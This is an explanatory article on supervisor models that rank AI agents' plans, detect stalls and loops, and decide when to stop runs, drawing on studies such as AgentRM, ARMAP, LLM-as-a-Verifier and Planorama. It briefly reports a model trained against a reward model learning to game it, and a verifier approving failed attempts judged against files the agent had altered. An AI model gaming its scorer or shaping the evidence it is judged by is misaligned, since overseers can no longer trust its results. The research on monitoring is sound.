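# Supervisor models for AI agents: ranking plans, detecting stalled progress and stopping loops

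## Why agents need watching, and what a supervisor is asked to do

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It acts, reads the result and acts again until it stops. People use agents to write software, search the web and fill in forms. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and it can fail even if no single step looks like a mistake. The agent may start from a poor plan, repeat itself or keep working on a task it will never finish, and every further step takes time and costs money.

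A supervisor is a model or program, separate from the agent, that judges the agent's plans or progress and can select a plan, give advice or stop the run. Engineers sometimes call it a "baby-sitter", though the nickname has no clear origin or settled meaning. Ecosyste.ms' *agentsitter.ai* (2025), a catalogue entry for a small open-source tool, uses it for a program that intercepts an agent's web requests and submits them for approval. At the software company WorkOS, by the summer of 2026, three engineers had each assigned a second agent to "babysit" the first one's code, because agents were opening most of the pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and people had too little attention to spare. Developers also monitor agents for sabotage and deception, but that work has its own methods, and from here on "supervisor" means one used to help the agent succeed and to control cost.

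### The agent loop

An agent's loop is an ordinary piece of software wrapped around a language model. It goes round like this:

1. The program sends the model a prompt that contains the goal, a list of available tools and the record of the run so far.
2. The model returns some reasoning and one action, for instance a search or a command.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the record.
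4. The program returns to step 1, unless the model has declared the task finished or the run has hit a limit on steps or money.

A run's trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. Here is an invented one for an agent asked to find the price of a water pump.

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier's site should list the pump. | Search for the model number | A link to the supplier's catalogue page |
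| 2 | The price will be on this page. | Open the page | Error 403: access denied |
| 3 | The page did not load. Try again. | Open the page | Error 403: access denied |
| 4 | A better search may find the right page. | Search for the model number and "price" | The same link |
| 5 | This page should have the price. | Open the page | Error 403: access denied |
| 6 | Different wording may help. | Search for the model number and "cost" | The same link |

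Nothing in the program ends this run before the step limit. Each line of reasoning, including the one at step 5, is sensible on its own, so the problem is visible only when several steps are read together.

From step 2 onward the agent is in a loop, meaning that it repeats the same or nearly the same steps. A stall is a stretch of a run that brings the task no closer to completion, whether or not the steps repeat. Loops and stalls often coincide, as they do here, but either can occur without the other. If the agent had visited twenty other suppliers that didn't sell the pump, it would have stalled without looping. An agent that checks every minute whether a long software build has finished is looping, but it has a good reason to.

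Long runs also cost more than their length suggests, because the model processes the whole record again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model processes about 55,000 tokens over ten steps and about 820,000 over forty. The run is four times as long but uses about fifteen times as many tokens, although the provider may charge less for text it has already processed.

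### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

The public learned of such programs in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a games and software company, released AutoGPT on 30 March, according to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?* It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to split a user's goal into subtasks and work through them. The venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI in the same weeks, and *Fortune* published Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023) on 15 April.

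BabyAGI was the simpler of the two. One call to the model carried out the first task on a list, another wrote new tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list by priority. The original script ran these calls in an infinite loop. The version in LangChain's *BabyAGI*, part of a popular programming library, stops when the list is empty or after a maximum number of rounds. Because one of the calls adds tasks, the list may never empty, and the maximum may be the only thing that ends the run.

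In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Dan Chen of the investment firm Sequoia Capital describes how AutoGPT worked, after reading the code of several agents. The program gave the model its goal, a set of actions, a history of messages and a workspace for files. After the model proposed an action, a second call asked it to review the action and explain why it was good or bad. The program then paused for the user's input before repeating the cycle. AutoGPT therefore already had a critic of sorts, but the critic was the same model and judged one action at a time. It was the user who noticed when the run as a whole was making no progress.

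One early user complained of AutoGPT "getting stuck in 'do_nothing' loops". Sequoia Capital, in a companion piece to Chen's, observed that agents struggled to know when to "take a step back" and that repeated calls to the model cost money. In Chen's example, which resembles the water pump, an agent tries to read a tweet, gets a 403 error, and does not infer that logging in might change the response. Some of the problems came from the goals users set. A blogger at Thought Eddies who set AutoGPT to work on his investments included the goal of evaluating the portfolio "continuously", which could never be completed.

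Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, repeated the complaint that users had to watch AutoGPT in case it got caught in a loop, and called this "easy enough to fix". Chen also thought a loop "should be easy to detect". They were right about the simplest kind, which a program can detect by checking whether the last few actions and observations match. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, does this with fixed rules. Steps 2, 3 and 5 of the invented run would set off such an alarm if the rule allowed for the searches in between. The tour of twenty suppliers would not, since no two of its steps are alike, and the agent waiting for its build would set off a false alarm. Software libraries still include components to detect loops or stalled plans. KodeAgent, for example, has an "Observer", a language model that rereads the agent's chat history at intervals to look for them.

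### What the supervisor would do

The proposal that came out of this period gives the supervisor three jobs: ranking plans, judging progress and detecting loops.

A supervisor ranks plans by comparing several candidate plans or actions for the same task before the agent commits to one. Chen's wish list for better agents included "a discriminator to rank actions", which could be a simple prompt asking for a score out of ten or a numerical model built for the purpose. A supervisor can also rank whole attempts after they are finished. Generating N candidates and keeping the one the scorer ranks highest is called best-of-N.

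To judge progress, the supervisor reads an unfinished trajectory and estimates whether the task will succeed. This is the hardest job to define, because an agent that has spent ten steps reading documentation may be lost or may be one step from the answer. To detect loops, the supervisor compares recent steps with earlier ones, which requires a record of the run but, in easy cases, no judgment about the task.

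In 2023, Seth Herd, who writes on the alignment of language-model agents, worked out a version of plan review that he called internal independent review. Whenever the agent produces a plan, the surrounding program asks a fresh instance of a language model how likely the plan is to achieve the stated goals. The program can also ask further fresh instances how the plan might fail, what its worst side effect could be, and how probable each outcome is. It then averages the probabilities. If the likely harm passes a threshold, the program sends the plan back for revision or asks a human. A general language model prompted to evaluate another model's work in this way is called an LLM judge.

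The review is independent only in the sense that the fresh instance has not read the deliberation that led to the plan. A long chain of bad reasoning therefore cannot sway it, though a biased description of the plan still can. Herd was mainly interested in safety, but he included the plan's efficacy because developers would want that check anyway, and adding a safety check to it takes little extra work. As evidence that this kind of scaffolding helps, he cited Tree of Thoughts, a method in which GPT-4 proposes partial solutions, evaluates them and prunes the poor ones. It raised the success rate on a number puzzle called the game of 24 from 4% to 74%. However, a partial solution to that puzzle is easy to assess by checking whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and there is no such test for a half-finished market report.

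Herd conceded two difficulties that apply to any supervisor. The first is that the reviewer has blind spots, and if it is the same model as the agent, it presumably shares many of the agent's. The second is that whoever builds the agent will be under pressure to weaken a review that uses too many resources or vetoes too many plans. This second problem depends on how much harm a wrong veto does compared with a bad plan.

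### Execution monitoring in robotics

Researchers in robotics and automated planning had been working on the same problem for decades under the name of execution monitoring. Fritz's survey, *Execution Monitoring* (2005), divided the work into stages. The agent has observations and the model of the world it used to make its plan, which predicts what each action will change. Diagnosis estimates the actual state of the world and the events that led to it. State evaluation checks whether the plan still holds in that state. If it does not, replanning repairs the plan or makes a new one.

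Fritz thought state evaluation was the most neglected stage. Almost any surprise matters in a toy problem, but most surprises in the real world do not, and a robot whose monitor reacted to every one would never finish its task. He also wanted monitors to check whether a plan was still the best one available, while most systems checked only whether it could still work.

PLANEX, one of the earliest monitors, ran on the mobile robot Shakey in 1972. For each action in the plan, it stored the facts that had to be true for the plan to reach the goal from that action onward. On every cycle, it first checked whether the goal had been met and, if so, stopped. Otherwise it worked backwards from the last action until it found one whose facts were all true, and carried that action out. If no action qualified, the plan had failed and the robot needed a new one. This method let the robot skip steps that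 events had made unnecessary and retry actions that had not worked.

Fritz explained a flaw in this retrying. Suppose the model includes the rule that pushing a door opens it, but the door is bolted. After every push the robot is still at the door, so the conditions for pushing are met, but the conditions for the next action never are. PLANEX therefore pushes the door forever, a kind of loop that AutoGPT's users also saw. The monitor compares the world with the plan correctly each time, but it doesn't count how often it has been in the same situation, and it can't detect that its model of doors is wrong.

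Monitoring was easier for PLANEX in one respect than it is for the supervisor of a language-model agent. A classical planner specifies in advance what each action should change, so the monitor has a definite expectation to check. A language-model agent usually does not write this down, so its supervisor has to infer what the agent expected from its reasoning, then use the observation to judge whether it happened.

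Researchers in the older field also knew that too many warnings can be a problem. In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003) built two assistants for people in charge of many agents at once. One was for army units with hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles, and the other was for a handful of cooperating robots. They found that reporting every possible problem was fairly easy, but that a user would soon ignore an assistant that did so. They therefore had the assistants estimate each alert's value to the user at that moment and issue only those worth the interruption. Domain experts judged fewer than 10% of the resulting alerts to be unwanted.

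### How a reward model learns to score

A supervisor that ranks plans or judges progress needs a score. The score can come from an LLM judge or from a reward model, which is trained to rate the quality of a piece of text or a trajectory as a number. Chatbot developers have trained reward models for years, so reusing one would be the least expensive way for them to get a supervisor.

The usual training data are people's choices between pairs of answers. Take a prompt *x* and two answers, of which a person preferred *a* to *b*. The reward model *r* gives each answer a score, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers *a*:

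P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 points gives 0.12. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

L = −log P(*a* preferred to *b*)

averaged over all the pairs. When the model already has *a* ahead by 2 points, the loss is about 0.13 and the pair changes little. When it has *a* behind by 2 points, the loss is about 2.13 and the pair pushes the scores hard in the other direction. The result is a preference-trained reward model.

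The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt does not change it. This is harmless for ranking plans, where all the candidates address the same task. It is a problem for deciding when to stop a run, which requires an absolute judgement, because a score of 3 does not correspond to any particular chance of success.

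The other consequence is that the scores measure what raters tend to like, which is a proxy for solving the problem. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called a reward model "just a vibe check" for this reason, and added that a model trained against it for too long learns to game it (quoted in Willison, 2024). The proxy may be close enough for a poem, but a rater can easily prefer a fifteen-step plan that reads well and fails at step nine. The Planorama experiment tested directly whether people and reward models make this mistake.

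An outcome-trained reward model learns from whether attempts succeeded. Each recorded run gets a label *z*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model outputs a probability *q*. A common loss is

L = −z log q − (1 − z) log(1 − q)

which is smallest, on average, when *q* equals the true frequency of success among runs that look like this one. To judge unfinished runs, a developer can cut each trajectory at several points and give every piece the label of the final result. The model then learns to estimate, from the first ten steps, how the whole run will end. The label makes the difference here, more than the formula: a developer can also feed successful and failed attempts at the same task into the pairwise formula, and will get a scorer that knows about success but only ranks.

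Outcome labels have drawbacks. Each run has to be judged a success or failure, which is simple when software has tests but harder when the product is a report. Estimates learned from these labels reflect the agent that produced the training runs, and a better agent may recover from positions where that agent would have failed. The labels are also coarse, because an agent that clicks a disabled button six times and then finds another way gets the same success label as one that never clicked it. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) criticizes success measures in general for the same reason and starts instead from users' remarks, such as the advice not to click a disabled button again.

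### When to stop a run

Suppose the supervisor does have a good estimate of success. Let *p* be the probability that the run succeeds if it continues, *V* the value of a finished task, and *c* the expected cost of the remaining steps. The money already spent is gone either way and drops out of the comparison. Stopping is worth 0 from here on, and continuing is worth pV − c. The supervisor should therefore let the run continue when

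pV > c, or equivalently p > c/V.

If success is worth 10 dollars and finishing the run will cost 1 dollar, continuing makes sense whenever the chance of success is above 10%. Agents often cost little compared with the value of their work, so this threshold is often low, and a run that will probably fail can still be worth finishing.

The rule treats the decision as final, but a supervisor can usually look again later, so the rule stops too early when a little more spending would reveal a lot. Suppose success is worth 10 dollars, and the next few steps cost 20 cents and have a 16% chance of getting the agent past an obstacle. If the agent gets past it, it succeeds half the time at a further cost of 80 cents. If it doesn't, the run fails. The overall chance of success is 8%, and continuing to the end without checking again costs 1 dollar, so a supervisor following the rule would stop. But a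 supervisor that pays the 20 cents, looks again and continues only if the agent is past the obstacle expects to gain 0.16 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.80) − 0.20, or about 47 cents.

Restarting changes the sum in the other direction. If a fresh run would succeed with probability p₀ at cost c₀, then abandoning the present run is worth p₀V − c₀ rather than 0, provided that figure is positive. Continuing now has to beat it:

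pV − c > p₀V − c₀.

Suppose V is 10 dollars. A struggling run has a 30% chance of success and would cost another 1 dollar to finish, while a fresh run has a 60% chance and would cost 1.50 dollars. Continuing has an expected net value of 2 dollars, which passes the first test. Restarting is worth 4.50 dollars, so the supervisor should stop the struggling run and start a fresh one.

That comparison allows one choice or the other. Often the user can let the current run finish, see that it failed, and then start again, as many times as necessary. If the attempts are independent, a fresh start needs 1/p₀ attempts on average, so getting to success that way costs c₀/p₀ and is worth R = V − c₀/p₀. Continuing first is worth pV − c + (1 − p)R. Setting this above R and simplifying gives

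p/c > p₀/c₀.

The value of the task no longer matters, only the chance of success per dollar. In the example, the current run offers 0.30 per dollar and a fresh one 0.40, so restarting is still better, but by much less than before. This result depends heavily on the assumption that runs are independent. If the agent is stuck because the task is beyond its ability, the next run will get stuck too, and a supervisor that cannot tell an unlucky run from a hopeless task will pay for the same failure several times.

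### Counting a supervisor's mistakes

A supervisor can only estimate *p*, so some of its stops will be wrong. To count them, researchers can let every run finish, then apply the supervisor to the recorded trajectories to see which runs it would have stopped. Here is a made-up example with 100 runs.

| | Supervisor stops the run | Supervisor lets it continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have succeeded | 6 | 54 | 60 |
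| Would have failed | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The false alarm rate is the share of runs the supervisor stops among those that would have succeeded, here 6 of 60, or 10%. The catch rate is the share it stops among those that would have failed, here 28 of 40, or 70%. Some papers call the catch rate "recall", while others use "recall" for the share of successful runs that the supervisor lets finish, here 90%.

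This supervisor may lose money despite its respectable-looking figures. At the earlier prices, a success is worth 10 dollars and a stopped run had 1 dollar left to spend. The 28 correct stops therefore save 28 dollars, while the 6 false alarms lose 9 dollars net each, or 54 in all. The user ends up 26 dollars worse off than with no supervisor. The stopping rule leads to the same conclusion, since 6 of the 34 stopped runs would have succeeded, which is 18% and well above the 10% threshold. If a success were worth only 4 dollars, the same supervisor would leave the user 10 dollars better off.

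A supervisor's usefulness also depends on how often the agent fails. Wilkins and colleagues cite a finding that 86% of alarms in a pediatric intensive care unit were false. That figure is a share of all alarms, unlike the false alarm rate defined above, and it can be high even when that rate is low. If the supervisor in the table monitors 1,000 runs from an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, it will stop 95 good runs and 35 bad ones, so 73% of its alarms will be false. As agents improve, a supervisor with fixed error rates will stop more good runs and fewer bad ones.

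Both rates also depend on the supervisor's threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If three successful runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two failed runs score 0.5 and 0.2, the scorer orders five of the six success-failure pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. Treating the stop-or-continue decisions in the table as scores with only two values gives an AUROC of 0.80.

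AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore does not mean that the scores can serve as *p* in the stopping rule. AUROC can also mislead when the runs come from many different tasks. A scorer that only recognised easy tasks would rank most successes above most failures and so have a high AUROC, but it would not help in choosing between two attempts at the same task.

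## AgentRM: choosing among attempts with a reward model trained on outcomes

A developer can improve an agent's performance on a kind of task by training the agent itself or by training a reward model to choose among the agent's attempts. *AgentRM* (2025) compared the two approaches. Fine-tuning the agent, which means training its language model further on examples of the task, improved its results on the tasks it was trained on but made them much worse on other tasks. Fine-tuning a reward model and leaving the agent unchanged was more robust.

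A likely reason is that a bad scorer can do less damage than a bad agent. An agent that has learned habits from one shopping site carries them into a text game, where they affect every action. A reward model only chooses among actions that the unaltered agent proposed. If its scores for text games are noise, the result is about as good as a single attempt by that agent. The reward model does real harm only if its scores are systematically wrong, as they are in a later experiment.

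### Three ways to build the scorer

*AgentRM* tried three ways of scoring the steps of a run.

Explicit reward modelling gets its training scores from tree search. The program returns to a step in a run and lets the agent finish the run from there several times. The step's score is typically the average result. If three of four continuations succeed after the agent opens one product page, and one of four after it opens another, the two steps score 0.75 and 0.25. The reward model learns to predict these scores from the trajectory, so it can score a new run without any branching. This method can give credit to good steps that come before a mistake, whereas labelling every step of a failed run 0 penalizes them too. But it requires many extra runs and an environment that can be reset to an earlier state.

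Implicit reward modelling needs only the final results. The developer takes a language model π₀, trains a copy π, and defines the score of a trajectory τ as

r(τ) = β log [π(τ) / π₀(τ)]

where β is a constant that sets the scale. Training pushes *r* up for successful runs and down for failed ones. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step, and that term serves as the step's score. If π makes a step twice as likely as π₀ did, the step scores about 0.69β. If π makes it half as likely, it scores −0.69β. Nobody has to label the steps.

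The remaining option was an LLM judge, which needs no training at all.

The program can then use the scores for best-of-N, where it picks the highest-scoring finished attempt, or for step-level beam search, where it chooses among unfinished runs at each step. For example, beam search might keep two unfinished runs, try three next actions from each, score the six results, and continue with the best two.

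*AgentRM* reports that its reward model improved the base agent by an average of 8.8 points across nine tasks of four types, putting it 4.0 points ahead of the best general-purpose agent trained by others. The gain was larger, 12.6 points, for an agent built on the bigger Llama 3 70B. On the three familiar tasks, adding the reward model to a fine-tuned agent beat the best specialised agent by 11.4 points, so a developer can train both the agent and the reward model. To get these gains, the agent has to produce several attempts or branches, where an ordinary agent produces one.

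### What choosing among attempts can gain

If an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task, five independent attempts will all fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one will succeed 83% of the time. A scorer that always picked a successful attempt when there was one would therefore raise the success rate from 30% to 83%. No scorer could raise it further, because it can only choose among the attempts the agent made.

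This example is close to the best case. With five attempts and a success rate of *p*, the most that selection can add is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − p

which peaks at about 53 points when *p* is 33%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, and one that succeeds 2% of the time at most 8.

As with restarts, though, an agent's attempts at a task are rarely independent. Suppose the 30% is an average, and the agent succeeds 50% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. The ceiling for five attempts then falls from 83% to 69%. If the agent always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, the ceiling is 30% and choosing among attempts doesn't help.

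The scorer's mistakes also limit the result. Suppose the five attempts are independent again, and the scorer approves 80% of successes and 20% of failures. The program submits one of the approved attempts at random, or any attempt at random if the scorer approves none. Of the approved attempts, 63% are successes, and the program submits a success 58% of the time. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 97%, but the chance of submitting a success rises only to 63%. Further attempts would barely help, because they add wrongly approved failures along with successes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a similar rule for agents that operate a computer through its screen, but submits the approved attempt in which the verifier has the most confidence. This raises the 63% limit only if the verifier is right more often when it is more confident.

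Extra attempts can also cost more than they earn. If a success is worth 10 dollars and each attempt costs 1.50 dollars, a single attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected net value of 1.50 dollars. Five attempts lose about 1.70 dollars on average with the imperfect scorer, and gain only about 80 cents with a perfect one. It is cheaper to make the attempts one at a time and stop at the first one the scorer approves. With the imperfect scorer, this succeeds just as often as making all five, 58% of the time, but needs only 2.4 attempts on average, for a net value of about 2.20 dollars. However, the scorer must be able to judge an attempt without comparing it to others, which a scorer trained on pairs may not be able to do.

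### ARMAP: learning from an environment without human labels

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ARMAP*, also trained a scorer and left the agent alone, but they generated the training data automatically:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, looks at an environment such as a simulated shop, invents a task, and attempts it.
2. The attempt often misses its goal, so the model rewrites the task to fit what it did. A run that set out to buy one pair of jeans and bought another becomes a successful run at buying the other pair.
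3. The model changes some of the actions to make a run that fails the rewritten task, for instance by choosing the wrong size.
4. A much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, learns from these pairs to score the successful run above the failed one.

This is only loosely training on outcomes, since a language model decided which runs counted as successes. The method needed little data, though, using 2,436 pairs for the shop (Webshop), 4,064 for ScienceWorld (a text simulation of elementary science experiments) and 37,885 for the game of 24.

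The gains from selection were uneven. With Llama 3.1 70B as the agent, choosing among up to ten attempts raised the Webshop score from 50.4 to 62.0, and choosing among up to a hundred raised success at the game of 24 from 6% to 19%. The score on familiar ScienceWorld tasks barely changed, from 57.2 to 57.3. The baseline in these comparisons is a "greedy" run, in which the model always takes its most probable output. Getting different attempts requires adding randomness, which lowered the average ScienceWorld score to 53.9, so selection there did little more than make up for that drop. With GPT-4o, a stronger agent, choosing among five attempts raised the success rate on simulated household tasks from 82% to 84% on one set and from 90% to 95% on another.

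Chen and colleagues also varied the scorer, and some versions did worse than picking an attempt at random. When they trained it to label each run as good or bad rather than to compare pairs, the same Llama agent scored 47.2 on the familiar ScienceWorld tasks, against 53.9 for a random pick. With a scorer trained on a twenty-fifth of the data, it scored 50.6. That last scorer still helped the weakest agent, Phi-3.5-mini, which rose from 9.6 to 13.9. They describe the loss in performance from using less data as undramatic, which is fair on average, but a scorer that is good enough for a weak agent can hurt a strong one, presumably because a strong agent's failures are harder to tell from its successes.

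Because the scorer is separate, the developer can change what it rewards without retraining anything. Subtracting the number of actions from each Webshop attempt's score cut the average length of the chosen attempt from 4.7 actions to 3.9, while the task score fell from 62.0 to 60.3. The user still pays to run the rejected attempts.

### Is judging easier than doing?

The case for a separate scorer often rests on the premise that judging a trajectory is easier than producing one. Chen and colleagues call this premise fundamental to their approach and cite work in the theory of computation. It is plainly true for some tasks, such as making 24 from 2, 5, 8 and 11. Finding a solution takes some trial and error, but anyone can check that (8 ÷ 2) × (11 − 5) works.

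AgentRM tests its premise by training the same 3-billion-parameter model in both roles. As an agent, the model scored 18.6 on the familiar ScienceWorld tasks. As a scorer guiding Phi-3.5-mini through a tree search, it reached 28.3. The paper's conclusion is that an agent is harder to learn than a reward model. These scores are weaker evidence for that than they appear, because the guided system could explore up to ten trajectories. When the scorer only chose the best of ten finished attempts, the result was 20.0, just 1.4 points above the agent. The tree search still reached 26.5 when a prompted Llama 3.1 70B replaced the trained scorer. Most of the lead seems to come from searching, which works with any passable scorer.

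Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in or near the upper right corner, so the mouse tended to learn to go to the corner. To correct this habit, they had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of the mouse's runs and trained a reward model on its preferences. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese 77% of the time, but could solve the maze itself only 10% of the time. They took this as a promising sign that a language model can supervise agents at tasks it cannot do.

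The two percentages are not directly comparable. Half of the 100 paths that GPT-4 judged did reach the cheese, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. If GPT-4 worked out some answers and guessed the rest, it worked out about 54% of them. Guessing rarely solves a maze, and GPT-4's few solutions were all for mazes that needed three moves or fewer. Correcting for guessing therefore narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The task is also unusually easy to check. The prompt gave the maze as a grid and the path as a list of coordinates, so a short program could have checked every path without error.

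Accuracy on an even mix of good and bad paths also overstates how reliable a judge's approvals will be when the agent usually fails. If GPT-4 was equally accurate on both kinds of path and the agent reached the cheese in only 10% of its runs, about 27% of the runs GPT-4 approved would be real successes.

For other tasks, judging an answer is no easier than finding one. One ScienceWorld task asks the agent to pick out the animal with the shortest life span. The agent correctly chose a dragonfly in one attempt and chose a chipmunk in another, but Chen and colleagues' reward model scored the chipmunk higher. Scoring that choice correctly requires the same fact as making it. The score can also fail to reflect a requirement. When asked for fluoride-free toothpaste, the agent found some in one attempt, but the reward model gave a higher score to an attempt that bought toothpaste with fluoride in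 the right size and at an acceptable price. Judging is easier when testing an answer takes less work than searching for one, and when the judge applies the test.

### Selection with current models

By 2026 agents succeed much more often, so choosing among their attempts has less room to improve results. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on two coding benchmarks and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose among the finished attempts.

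| Benchmark | Attempts at each task | Average single attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 (command-line tasks) | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | One each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Both of the earlier obstacles appear here. All five of GPT-5.5's attempts failed on about 8% of the tasks, whereas five attempts would nearly always include a success if each had an independent 83.1% chance. Using the judge gained 3.4 of the 9.0 points available on Terminal-Bench and 2.1 of the 8.3 available on SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three agents on SWE-bench, scored 76.8% alone, and adding the other two and a judge raised that by 1.4 points.

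The selector in these experiments is an LLM judge with no special training but a new scoring method. An ordinary judge outputs a single score, which on Terminal-Bench tied the two attempts in about 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues instead average 20 possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. They repeat this several times for each of three criteria. In 100 trials comparing the same two attempts to speed up a database query, the ordinary judge produced 88 ties and 12 correct rankings, while the averaged score produced 77 correct rankings, 23 wrong ones and no ties. Over many pairs of attempts, the method ranked the successful one higher about 78% of the time.

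It is unclear whether training a special scorer is still worthwhile. In *ARMAP*, the trained 3-billion-parameter model beat a prompted model more than twenty times its size. Kwok and colleagues found the reverse on videos of robots. Their prompted general model picked the run that had made more progress in 87.4% of pairs, against 81.4% for the best reward model trained on robot data. The same general model was right in only 70.8% of pairs when it had to write down a single number, so the difference comes from how the score is read from the model.

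*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which gives agents one retry after a failed attempt, likewise concludes that the room for improvement is now in selecting attempts, not generating them. One way to improve the selector is to let it run its own checks. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) replay an attempt's commands in a fresh copy of the task's environment and inspect what the agent left behind. One model writes a list of requirements from the task description and the environment's initial state. It doesn't see the attempt, so the agent's account can't narrow the goal. Other models devise, carry out and review a check for each requirement. An ordinary program then turns the results into a verdict, ranging from "verified" down to "refuted".

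Sun and colleagues tested their verifier on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with five recorded attempts each. All five attempts had passed on 50 tasks and none had on 3, so the choice mattered on the other 36. The verifier got 30 of those right. With the same underlying model, a version of Kwok and colleagues' method that reads written scores got 24. The strongest published version of that method, which uses a different model, got about 28. The comparison may favour the new verifier, because Sun and colleagues count a task as solved if any attempt tied for first place passed, and their verifier's few possible verdicts produce ties more easily than finely graded scores do.

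The six misses show that running checks doesn't remove the need for judgment. In two cases the verifier approved a failed attempt after comparing it with files the agent itself had altered. In two it rejected the only good attempt because it read a clause of the task too literally, and in two it could not run the decisive check. The verifier also found an error the benchmark had missed in an agent's fast routine for a matrix problem. It tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the routine gave a wrong answer. Checking this thoroughly is slow, and runs took about ten times as long when Sun and colleagues attached the verifier to a working agent.

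### Choosing before or after acting

All of these selectors except beam search wait until the attempts are over, which works only if the attempts have no real-world effects. In Webshop, every attempt can end with a click on "Buy Now" because the shop is simulated, but in a real shop best-of-ten would place ten orders. Coding suits the method because the program can give each attempt its own copy of the files and discard the copies it doesn't select. Beam search needs even more control over the environment, since the program has to copy it in the middle of a run.

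Where running the real environment is impractical, a developer can simulate part of it. *SWE-World* (2026) ranks attempts to repair software without running the tests. A trained model predicts the test report for each attempt and whether the repair works. The program runs the model several times on each attempt and submits the one with the best average score. This avoids setting up each piece of software, but the selection is only as reliable as the model's predictions.

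Another option is to rank possible next actions before carrying one out, which avoids having to complete *n* runs to choose among them. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) has the agent propose several next actions, scores them against the record of the run so far, and carries out only the highest-scoring one, so no rejected action has to be undone. To save more computation, it does this only at critical steps, where the best action is enough better than the usual one to justify the extra samples. However, the scorer has to predict which action will turn out best without seeing any of their results.

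Ranking whole plans at the start of a run takes even less computation, because the candidates are only text and the agent has not yet acted. However, the scorer also has the least information at that point. For the agent that was looking for the price of a water pump, a plan to open the supplier's catalogue page reads the same whether the page will load or return error 403.

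## Planorama: do people and reward models prefer the plans that help?

A supervisor can rank plans before a run only if it can tell from the text which plan will work. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people and models can do this. They built an interface called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 multi-step questions with the help of plans written by language models. Participants predicted which of two plans would help them more, and the researchers separately measured which one did. They also gave the same choice to six reward models and an LLM judge, and had an agent carry out the plans. People's predictions were only slightly more accurate than chance. The reward models did worse than chance at picking the plans that helped the agent.

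### How Planorama worked

Half of the questions were arithmetic word problems, and the rest were trivia that took several lookups, such as who built the castle named after the city where the author of *Species Plantarum* studied. GPT-4o had answered all of them incorrectly without a plan. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans of about three steps, which differed in strategy, length or detail. The models were told not to reveal the answer or any intermediate result, so a plan could help only by guiding the work.

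A round went like this:

1. The participant read the question and both plans, then picked the plan that seemed likelier to lead to a quick, correct answer, or declared a tie.
2. The program assigned one of the two plans at random, whatever the participant had picked.
3. The participant worked through that plan one step at a time, using a calculator for arithmetic or a search tool for trivia.
4. The participant submitted an answer and could keep trying until it was right or 180 seconds had passed.

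Participants made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times. The program assigned plans without using these choices, so people who liked a plan and people who disliked it both tried it. A third of the participants skipped the comparison and did about as well as the rest, so making a prediction doesn't seem to have changed how people worked.

A helpful plan, in this experiment, is one that leads people to a correct first answer in little time. Only about eight people followed each plan, and one plan might by chance have had the better problem-solvers. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method for scoring exams in which the questions differ in difficulty and the candidates in ability. It models the chance of a correct answer as

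P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

where θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ sets how much skill matters. If γ is 1, a person of skill 1 has a 73% chance when the difficulty is 0 and a 50% chance when it is 1. The difficulty also enters a second formula, which predicts how long a correct answer takes. Since both plans in a pair address the same question, the plan with the lower difficulty is the more helpful one.

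### How often the preferred plan was the better one

The table shows how often each way of choosing picked the more helpful plan of the two. Guessing would score 50%.

| Way of choosing | More helpful to people: arithmetic | More helpful to people: trivia | More helpful to the agent: arithmetic | More helpful to the agent: trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of participants | 52.0% | 55.7% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
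| GPT-4o as LLM judge | 58.7% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
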